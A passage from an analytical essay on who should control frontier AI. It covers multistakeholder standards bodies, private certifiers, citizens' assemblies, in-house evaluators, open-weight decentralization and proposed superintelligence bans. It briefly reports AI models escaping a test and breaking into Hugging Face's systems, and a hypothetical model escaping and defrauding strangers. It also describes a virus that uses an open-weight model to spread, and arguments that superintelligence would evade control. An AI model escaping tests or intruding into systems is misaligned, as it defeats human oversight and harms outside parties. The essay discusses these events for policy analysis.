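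| Multistakeholder body | Several kinds of non-state party, with or without governments | ICANN, which manages internet names |

A proposal can fall between these rows. Demis Hassabis describes his standards body as either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organization. It belongs in this section because he wants independent experts and open-source developers on its board. If company executives held all the seats, it would count as industry self-regulation.

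### The internet precedent

Supporters often point to the internet, which has no government of its own. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the system that matches website names to the numerical addresses of computers. A nominating committee chooses eight of the 16 voting members of its board. Groups representing address registries, domain-name businesses and internet users choose seven, and the chief executive holds the last seat. Governments advise the board but have no vote on it. Most of ICANN's funding comes from fees on domain names.

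Companies that sell domain names follow ICANN's rules because they depend on ICANN. A business that sells names ending in ".shop" needs those names to work on everyone's computer, which requires ICANN to list the ending in a central directory. AI developers have no such need, since their models run without a standards body's approval. A multistakeholder body for AI would therefore need another source of power, most likely a government. Even ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department until 2016.

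### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's model for such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes rules, examines brokers' records and punishes violations with fines, suspensions or expulsion. The SEC must approve most of the rules and can overturn the penalties. Brokers elect part of FINRA's board, but members from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it.

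Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law forbids most brokers to deal with the public unless they belong to FINRA. But in 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private organization probably can't use that much government power without a government check. A private body that could ban AI models would face the same legal problem.

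Hassabis wants his proposed body to work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests for hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. Any model that scored above a threshold on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether its weights were open or closed. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

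He doesn't say who would appoint the board or how many seats the companies would have. This is a serious gap because he expects the industry to provide most of the money. FINRA is also funded by the companies it regulates, but it has thousands of them and can make them pay. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If one of them voluntarily paid a fifth of the budget, the board would find it hard to fail that company's next release. Legally requiring companies to pay fees set by a fixed formula would reduce the problem.

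At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, with no penalty for refusing. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers "if deemed necessary", though Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law, which is a good reason for an official body to arrange it.

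The plan does less to address models that a company keeps for its own use. The review comes before release, so a developer could use an untested model internally for months, including to build the next one. Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026). The White House has since chosen audits by company boards instead.

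### Ball's competing certifiers

Hassabis proposes one body, while Ball (2025) proposes several in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* because he thinks regulation suffers from being a monopoly. A legislature would create a commission to license private organizations, which would write safety and security standards. Each developer would choose an organization to join, and that organization would certify developers that meet its standards and audit them once a year. The organizations would judge whole companies instead of single models, partly because developers now update their models almost every week. Judging whole companies would also bring internal models under the standards.

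Ball wants the commission to combine officials who know about AI with members appointed by Congress and the president, ideally from universities and research. The officials might include the head of the US AI Safety Institute, who could have little independence. The government has since renamed the institute twice and still keeps it inside the Commerce Department, according to Kornbluh (2026) in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.

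The private organizations would choose their own leaders. A law could still bar people who had recently worked for AI companies from the organizations' boards, cap the proportion of staff from the industry, or make staff sell their AI shares. Ball expects private funders, such as philanthropists, to pay for the work. The organizations would compete on cost, so developers would presumably pay fees too.

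Joining is voluntary, and the reward is protection from some lawsuits. If a customer used a certified developer's model to hurt someone, the victim could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful injuries. Ball compares this to phone fraud, where victims can't sue the phone company. The protection would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also not cover harm from a company's own use of AI, such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding strangers.

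A developer that refused certification would forgo only protection from lawsuits, so the plan works only if developers fear being sued. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects a 2% chance each year of losing a $2 billion case over a customer's misuse. Protection is then worth $40 million a year, and the developer should join if meeting the standards costs $30 million. If courts are lenient and the chance is only 1%, protection is worth $20 million and the developer should stay out. Strict courts would lead more developers to join, but the protection would then block compensation that victims would otherwise have won.

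Developers might all choose the most lenient organization. To deter this, Ball proposes that the commission be able to revoke an organization's license if it finds the organization negligent, and every developer the organization certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits at once. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax certifier that also certifies careless companies. This might work while several certifiers have similar numbers of members. But if all the leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its license would expose the whole industry to lawsuits, and few commissioners would dare to do it.

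Ball took much of the idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's paper on "regulatory markets". In their version, companies can choose their regulator but must have one. Ball drops that requirement, which makes his plan easier to pass, but companies can also ignore it much more easily. He calls the plan a hybrid of public and private governance. It counts as multistakeholder because private organizations write the standards while academics and appointees of elected politicians oversee them, but it promises no seats to civil society.

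### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, start from the AI race. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both said in September 2026 that AI development should slow down. But each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. The hunters would all prefer a stag, but they must cooperate to catch one, while each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate will go after a hare.

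For example, suppose each country gets a payoff of 4 if both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 3 if it races, whatever the other does. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which is better than racing only if *p* is above 75%. A trusted observer who raised *p* from 60% to 90% for both countries could therefore end the race without coercing either one.

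The conclusion assumes that a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown, and some leaders disagree. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Someone who believes this might value racing at 5 if the rival slows down. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and proof that China had slowed down would be a reason to speed up. Landemore and Tang deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. If they are wrong, an observer can't solve the dilemma.

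They argue that assurance requires both inspection and a witness whom all sides find credible. They want that witness to be an independent citizens' assembly that represents the world's diversity. Landemore had described how a global assembly might come about a month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, though there its task was to settle principles for AI in general. Her plan has three stages:

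1. AI companies ask hundreds of millions of their users what AI should and should not do, and AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People discuss and revise the draft online, with AI moderators.
3. Citizens' assemblies meet in every country and region, and a global assembly approves, changes or replaces the result.

The organizers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot, much as courts select jurors, but somebody still has to decide whom the assembly should represent. Such panels have historically had tens or hundreds of members, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. The US government would hardly let it decide how fast American companies develop AI, and Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with Beijing.

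The plan for funding and convening the assemblies makes independence even harder. Landemore asks technology companies to put resources behind the process, governments to fund the assemblies, and the United Nations, itself an organization of governments, to convene the last one. Companies and governments would thus pay for an assembly that is meant to be independent of them. Landemore also acknowledges a problem with the models that would write the first draft. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that their values were often more extreme than the average person's.

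An assembly's result would have no legal force, so a company or government could refuse to follow it. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts can't enforce but which has gained influence over decades. She expects that those who refuse would lose diplomatic credibility, as well as access to shared safety research and preferential chip supplies. Losing the chips is the most substantial of these penalties, but it depends mainly on the United States and its allies, which control the supply, so an assembly could hardly use it against Washington.

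An assembly also can't respond quickly to events. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures or choosing an emergency response, but can set limits in advance. To govern the pace of AI, members could decide which capabilities should trigger a pause, and evaluators could report when a model had them. This division of work would be realistic if the decision were binding. *AI and democratic publics* criticizes such panels for assuming that democracy can do without power and politics. The criticism is especially strong here because the assembly would be asking the world's most powerful companies and states to give up an advantage.

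Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for a more modest version, in which citizens would advise an intergovernmental process. It wants their deliberations to become part of international AI governance, and in July it sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue.

| Function | Hassabis | Ball | Landemore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding release and use | Companies, within the body's tests | Companies | Companies, under public pressure |
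| Making rules | The standards body | Competing private organizations | The assembly, without legal force |
| Inspecting | The standards body and federal agencies | The private organizations, every year | Independent evaluators |
| Stopping | The standards body, once a law requires its approval | Nobody | Nobody |

All three plans leave ownership and development with the companies. Only Hassabis's would ever stop a model, and it would need a government's help.

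### Expertise, legitimacy, speed and reach

The first argument for multistakeholder control is expertise. Most people who understand frontier models work or used to work for the companies that make them, and a body that includes them should write better tests than one that doesn't. But it may also adopt the companies' views. Ball makes this complaint about government agencies, and points out that it can happen without corruption, because regulators who know less than a company tend to defer to it. He hopes that specialized private organizations would know more, but they would also need customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage bonds they rated, and gave top grades to many bonds that later collapsed.

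AI companies have a similar reason to want good grades. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit that would restrict them. It recommends limits that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that choosing members by lot protects a body against capture. A lottery makes it hard to know whom to lobby beforehand, but the chosen citizens need experts to brief them, and companies could try to influence which experts are chosen.

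Legitimacy is a better reason to include more people in these decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue that societies should decide democratically how much risk to human life they will accept from AI. So far, they write, AI companies and safety organizations have mostly proposed the answers. A multistakeholder body could include other people, but someone has to choose them, and there is no obvious list. Hassabis mentions seats for open-source developers but not for workers or people outside the United States. An election avoids this problem by giving every citizen a vote. Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. Even a perfectly representative assembly would struggle with accountability, because voters can't remove its members.

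Private bodies may also work faster than governments. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* summarizes a discussion in which Mansbach argued that traditional regulation lacks the speed and technical ability to keep up with AI. He was presenting a plan from Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, and it is much like Ball's own. Hassabis would renew his tests perhaps every three months, which is quick for a regulator. But Ball admits that the British and American governments staffed their AI safety institutes well, so private bodies may have little advantage in hiring. Adding more parties also slows decisions. Landemore expects a first draft in months, but the full process would take years.

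Finally, a private organization can work in many countries without a treaty. A Korean developer could apply to an American certifier if both wanted it. Enforcing rules across borders is harder. Hassabis's body could keep a Chinese model out of the American market but not out of Brazil's, and protection from American lawsuits means little to a developer that American courts can't reach. These bodies therefore have a good claim to write standards and test models, but a weak claim to stop a model unless a state gives them the power.

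### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic's systems, and within hours Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In an October update on independent evaluators, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now had such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

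None of them can stop a release, but they have some influence. A company that expects METR to report a broken promise has a reason to keep it, and a bad report could alarm customers, investors or a court. Newspapers have the same kind of influence, and they aren't said to control frontier AI. An outsider has a share of control if the company must wait when the outsider objects, and neither company has to wait. The evaluators also depend on the companies to invite them. Their work is best classified as outside inspection of privately controlled AI, and someone who thinks it sufficient belongs with those who trust private firms.

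Landemore and Tang add that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk limits, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that such testing is harmful because it shifts the burden of proof, so that companies no longer have to show that a model is safe before they build it. A reader of the essay replied that lawmakers find it easier to require inspections when inspectors already exist. The reply is persuasive up to a point, since Congress could give evaluators control by forbidding companies to release models without their approval. METR's six people would then share control over Anthropic's releases, and it would matter much more who appointed and paid them.

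## Decentralized open communities

People who give this answer think no single body should be able to withhold frontier AI from others or control how they use it. They want developers to build the technology and spread it widely, unlike people who would trust no one with it. Most would keep ordinary laws against hacking and fraud, so they don't necessarily reject all oversight, though surveys sometimes combine support for decentralization and rejection of all oversight into one option.

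The usual way to spread AI is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But a developer can publish weights after making all the earlier decisions by itself, so a model called "open" may not have been developed openly.

### Three things called "open"

| Sense of "open" | What people share | What one organization can still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Copies of a finished model | What to train, whether to publish it, and whether to publish the next one |
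| Community production | The work or the computing power that training needs | The model's design and the conditions for joining |
| Community decision-making | The choices about training, release and rules | Formally nothing, though a few experienced members often lead |

A company can publish weights without either of the other two. On October 15, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of weights for a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta trained the model and chose when to release it. People who download it can alter their copies as they like, but they have no vote on what Meta trains next.

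Published weights may also come with conditions. In 2023, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected that Meta's Llama 2 wasn't open source because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI*. For example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the model. Developers also tend to keep their training data private, so outsiders can modify a model but can't rebuild it.

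BLOOM, a language model from 2022, is an example of community production. More than a thousand researchers from many countries planned it together, but they trained it on a French public supercomputer, so they depended on a government for the hardware.

Communities govern many software projects. The volunteers who maintain the Debian operating system elect a leader and vote on disputed policies. Members of such a community who lose an argument can copy the code and continue without the others, which limits what any leader can impose. Members of an AI community could do the same only if they had the model's weights and enough computing power to keep improving it.

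### Buterin's "d/acc"

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, gives the most developed version of this answer. In *d/acc* (2025), he explains the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include secure software, cheap tests for airborne viruses and tools that help people spot false claims.

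As a case for spreading frontier AI, the argument has three premises:

1. Concentrated control of AI is a greater danger than wide access to it.
2. If many people have capable AI, they can keep one another in check.
3. Defensive uses of AI can keep up with harmful ones.

The third matters most to Buterin. He thinks free societies do best where defense is easy. If attack is easy, he expects fighting until the strongest party takes control, so widely shared weapons could lead to the dictatorship that decentralization was supposed to prevent.

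### Is concentrated control the greater danger?

Buterin's main reason is that the people at the center are often the source of the risk. He argues that several governments funded research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He considers militaries the most likely culprits in an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety law. He also fears that AI will remove an old limit on dictators, who have always needed officials and soldiers who can refuse orders. AI could do the surveillance and the fighting instead.

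Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a related argument in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things and it would have to put some people's values above others'.

The main objection is that nobody can recall published weights. When the US government objected to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched them off for everyone. Nobody could have done that with copies on thousands of private computers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in support of open weights, concedes that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by early August.

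Developers who wait can still publish a model later, but they can't recall one they have published, which is a good reason to test it for longer first. It is a weaker reason to withhold models forever, because a government or company could use AI to take permanent control, the outcome Buterin fears, and that would also be irreversible. Whether publishing or withholding is the worse mistake depends on how likely each is to lead to irreversible harm, and nobody has a reliable estimate for either.

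### Can people check one another?

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would become fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but widely shared AI would help people repair every system.

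The comparison works best where two sides face each other under a judge. It works less well for an attack on a hospital, because the patients can't defend themselves with their own AI. People with the same model are also unequal if one of them can pay for more computing power. Meta plans to auction computing power to users who want more than the free version offers, so the richer party to a lawsuit could presumably buy more.

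Zuckerberg doesn't want everyone to have equally powerful AI. He expects police and armies to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He also proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of their models during training. This may be sensible, but it leaves the state well ahead of its citizens, and would do little to reassure people who support open models because they fear the state.

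Buterin is more doubtful that power would stay balanced. Ethereum relies on several competing programs so that a fault in one can't disable the network. One of them, Prysm, once had more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only after community members worked to reduce it. Buterin concludes that keeping a balance takes constant effort. He adds that if AIs can improve themselves, the strongest may become so much more capable than the others that nothing can restore the balance.

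The premise also assumes that people can control the AI they receive. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to pause advanced AI development, made this objection to Zuckerberg's essay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him asking why Meta thinks that it "or anyone" could control something so much smarter. If nobody can, giving everyone a copy only adds places where control might fail.

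### Can defense keep up?

The best recent evidence for the third premise comes from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the leading closed models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyze the attack, so it used open models that it could run itself. The attackers were closed models, so the incident also shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe.

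The case shows that defenders need models that will work for them in an emergency, but not that everyone needs the same models. A company could approve defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Advocates of openness can reply that a company's list will leave out most people who need protection, and that the company can shorten it whenever it wants.

Attackers gain from open weights too. Jack Clark describes in *Import AI 467* a prototype computer virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. The virus uses an open-weight model to break into a computer, then runs the model on that computer's graphics chips to work out how to infect more machines. If a virus like this depended on a closed model, the provider could cut off its access. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but he is describing other people's research.

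Zuckerberg replies that defenders will get more out of the same model because they have more computing power. That helps, but an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 flaws. Defenders find and repair 95 of them, and an attacker with less computing power finds 20. If the two searches are independent, the attacker will find on average 20 × 5% = 1 flaw that nobody has repaired. If the defenders repaired 99, the average would be 0.2. In practice both sides probably find the easiest flaws first, which favors defenders, but many organizations install repairs late, which favors attackers.

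Human bodies are harder to defend than computers because they can't receive software updates. Buterin describes how a society in 2042 might stop an engineered or natural pandemic with air filters, pocket virus detectors and vaccines that any modern clinic could make from published instructions. The criticism he found most convincing is that superintelligence may arrive long before such defenses do.

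He would respond to short timelines with more regulation, starting with legal liability. He would mainly hold users liable for harm they cause with AI, and might also hold companies liable if they leave their equipment so insecure that an AI can take it over. If that weren't enough, he would support a way to pause AI worldwide. Every industrial AI chip would need new signatures each week from three major international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. They would have to approve all the chips or none, so no army could get an exemption. He would aim to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

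Since all three bodies must sign, any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing. None could use this power to get ahead, because its own country's chips would stop too. Buterin would put this global stop button above the decentralized system if he became convinced that the danger was extreme, so he belongs in this section only while he thinks the danger is moderate.

### How far communities have got with training

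Open models can check the powerful only if someone supplies them. A community that trained its own models would not have to rely on a company's generosity, but training them is technically difficult. The chips in a data center exchange their results over very fast connections after every step of training. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full update is about 144 gigabytes, which takes more than three hours to upload at 100 megabits per second.

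Community projects get around this by communicating less. Each participant trains a separate copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. The participants combine these summaries and repeat the process. If they send only a hundredth of the full update, the upload takes about two minutes.

The table compares three such runs with models that companies trained and published.

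| Model | Who trained it | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (November 2024) | The startup Prime Intellect, with contributors on three continents | 10 billion | Close to the smaller Llama 2 models of 2023 |
| INTELLECT-2 (May 2025) | Prime Intellect, with outside contributors | 32 billion | Slightly better at math and coding than the Alibaba model it started from |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | The Templar project, open to anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | About level with the largest Llama 2 model of 2023 |
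| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Moonshot, a Chinese company | 1 trillion, 32 billion active | Among the best open-weight models of its time |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Meta | 816 billion, 42 billion active | The best American open-weight model, according to Meta |

Covenant-72B was the largest community run up to that point. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already used about seven times as many for its V3 model, published in December 2024.

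Communities don't seem to be catching up. Training Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computation as training INTELLECT-1 did 16 months earlier, which is roughly a fivefold increase per year. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation behind leading models has grown about as fast. Two runs are thin evidence for a trend, but so far they support Belfield's claim that open projects can't afford to build frontier models.

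These projects are also only partly communal. Training a model the size of Covenant-72B takes about a terabyte of memory, so each participant needed a server with several data-center chips. The project paid participants in cryptocurrency for their computing power, but Templar's staff designed the model, and the community had little say in decisions.

Companies publish the strongest open models, and the best are Chinese. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz cited Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 as examples of China's lead in open models. In its October announcement, Meta claimed first place in open models only within the United States. INTELLECT-2 started from a Chinese company's weights, as did its successor, INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect trained in a single cluster. Community developers therefore depend on companies that can stop publishing at any time.

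### Meta from 2024 to 2026

Meta did stop open release for a while. In July 2024 Zuckerberg had published an essay defending it when Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, its best model. He argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also gave commercial reasons. Apple's restrictions had constrained Meta's products, and he did not want to depend on another company's platform again. Giving Llama away also lost Meta no revenue, he wrote, because Meta did not sell access to its models. Columbia Journalism Review adds that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud service where it could offer a model cheaply, so it benefited from letting others host Llama.

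At that time both motives favored publishing, so Meta's behavior could not show which one mattered more. Later the motives came apart:

| Date | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would require care about which models to publish |
| April 2026 | Released its new flagship, Muse Spark, without the weights |
| August 2026 | Published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised a version of Muse Spark |
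| October 2026 | Published Muse Spark Open, but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed |

Commercial motives explain Meta's shifts between open and closed models better than a concern about concentrated control does. If that concern were Zuckerberg's main one, Meta should be most eager to publish its strongest models, since those give their owner the most power, but it now withholds them. Meta had begun to build models that it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Its shares rose 6% on the day it released Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Fortune (2026) suggests that the return to openness in August may have been an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

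Safety is another possible explanation. Zuckerberg never promised unconditional openness. He said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution the following year. A company worried about danger might well hold back its best model and publish it once rivals had something stronger, but a company worried about revenue would do the same. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta said as early as April 2026 that open models would follow. The sequence is stronger evidence against a principled commitment to decentralization than it is for either safety or revenue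 as the motive.

Zuckerberg still says he wants to distribute superintelligence to everyone. By this he mostly means personal agents that Meta would build, run and update. In his critique, *The Future is for Everyone*, Jeremy Daly writes, "Giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for its releases. Meta would therefore still own its models, develop them and decide on their release, so it belongs with private firms, though it gives some of its models away.

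Other companies' positions also follow their business interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and organized an alliance in favor of openness, whereas Anthropic sells access to closed models and didn't sign the July letter. OpenAI and Google did sign, although most of their own models are closed, which Mowshowitz takes as proof that signing required no sacrifice. A company's support for open weights is therefore poor evidence of whom it would trust with frontier AI. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, however, and Buterin has no frontier model to sell.

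### A limit on every holder

Publishing a model's weights limits anyone's later control over it, whatever the publisher's motives. If a European hospital had been running an open model on its own computers in June 2026, Washington's order to cut off foreigners would not have affected it. Companies lose control too. Grogan argues that a government with its own copy of the weights can use AI on its own terms, because no supplier can withdraw it. Some of the power that companies lose goes to armies. The Pentagon, for example, could have trained an open model to drop any refusals that stood in its way, without having to argue with Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

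Grogan's argument also depends on his claim that open models have matched the frontier. The US government evidently disagreed, since White House officials were negotiating for access to Mythos Preview about five weeks after he published the argument.

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. Mowshowitz supports the bill but points out that nobody can build such a switch into published weights, so the bill covers only models that a provider hosts. Congress would have to restrict publication to close this gap, and even then Americans could still download Chinese models.

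Open weights do not limit a developer's power over a model it has not yet published. Muse Spark was six months old when Meta released an open version. If AI progresses gradually, weights released after a six-month delay still give outsiders a useful check on developers. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a developer could gain a decisive lead in that time, and the older weights would do little to counter it.

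## Those who would entrust it to no one

Some people think that no government, company or community could safely hold certain AI systems, so nobody should build them. They usually mean superintelligence rather than today's frontier models. Most would keep existing AI tools and welcome new ones for medicine or self-driving cars, so they still need an opinion about who should control the AI they would allow.

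### Bans, conditional bans and halts

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to "permanently ban" superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules and a process for reviewing models. In June, Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. The two bills are compatible, since the public can share ownership of a company and still forbid it to build superintelligence. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British legislators also have a bill against superintelligence.

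The best-known proposal for a conditional ban is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It calls only for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, titled his post about it *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Other signatories may doubt that anyone will ever meet the conditions.

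*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt that might last decades. The halt would stop work at the current frontier, whereas the statement would let companies keep improving their models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want humanity to build advanced AI eventually, once researchers know how to do it safely. Few governments would agree to a halt today, so Barnett and Scher mainly ask for an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technology that would make a halt possible. A government could support building one without intending to use it.

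Wanting to delay superintelligence is different from wanting to entrust it to no one. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group expects someone to build it, so they still have to say who should control it.

### Why the holder might not matter

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for a ban in September 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot." He had set out the argument in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*:

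1. A superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until someone uses it.
2. Developers don't know how to control such a system, and research on control is falling further behind.
3. Even if one developer solved the problem, nothing would stop another from building a superintelligence without the solution.

If this is right, whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it, and it hardly matters whether the builder is OpenAI, the Pentagon or the United Nations. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, makes a similar case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He writes that before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere but calculated that this was extremely unlikely, whereas leading AI scientists are giving the opposite message.

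Someone would have to be very pessimistic about controlling superintelligence to conclude that it doesn't matter who holds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company in a race has a 90% chance of losing control and a careful international project has an 85% chance. Choosing the project over the company would then reduce the danger only slightly. If the chances were 20% and 5%, the same choice would remove three quarters of the danger.

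A less pessimistic person can still want a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. But that leaves a 90% chance that people survive, and someone might then control the most powerful technology ever built, so it would matter enormously who that was.

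Miotti and Browne both say that no country has an interest in anyone building a superintelligence. That is true of a government that shares their pessimism about controlling one, but a government that thinks it could probably keep control has a strong interest in building one first, so a ban would need enforcement.

### Who would enforce a ban?

Dean Ball, who designed the plan for competing private certifiers, asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he thinks a conditional ban would lead to a "sanctioned venue and institution" for building it, under the sole control of a group of governments, which already have armies and police. He considers this the worst possible way to build superintelligence.

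Ball is right that supporters of a halt tend to have a future developer in mind. Barnett and Scher suggest that an international scientific project, like CERN, might cautiously resume the work. Scher and colleagues would look for evidence of safety in a field's record of solving related problems over many years, which wouldn't require building a superintelligence first. But they expect the hardest problems to appear only in very capable systems. If so, the evidence might never be good enough, and the halt would become permanent.

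A permanent ban avoids the question of who builds superintelligence, but someone would still have to define it, inspect developers and punish violations.

| Proposal | When the ban would end | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Never | A new federal agency |
| Statement on Superintelligence | When there is scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| Miotti | Not stated | National governments, then a group of countries |
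| Scher and colleagues | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | A coalition led by the United States and China |

The bill's definition of superintelligence would alone give an enforcer a lot of power. The Future of Life Institute's statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." The bill's summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a much lower bar, including any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. An official could plausibly apply that to models already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Companies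 would care a great deal about who ran the new agency, because it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

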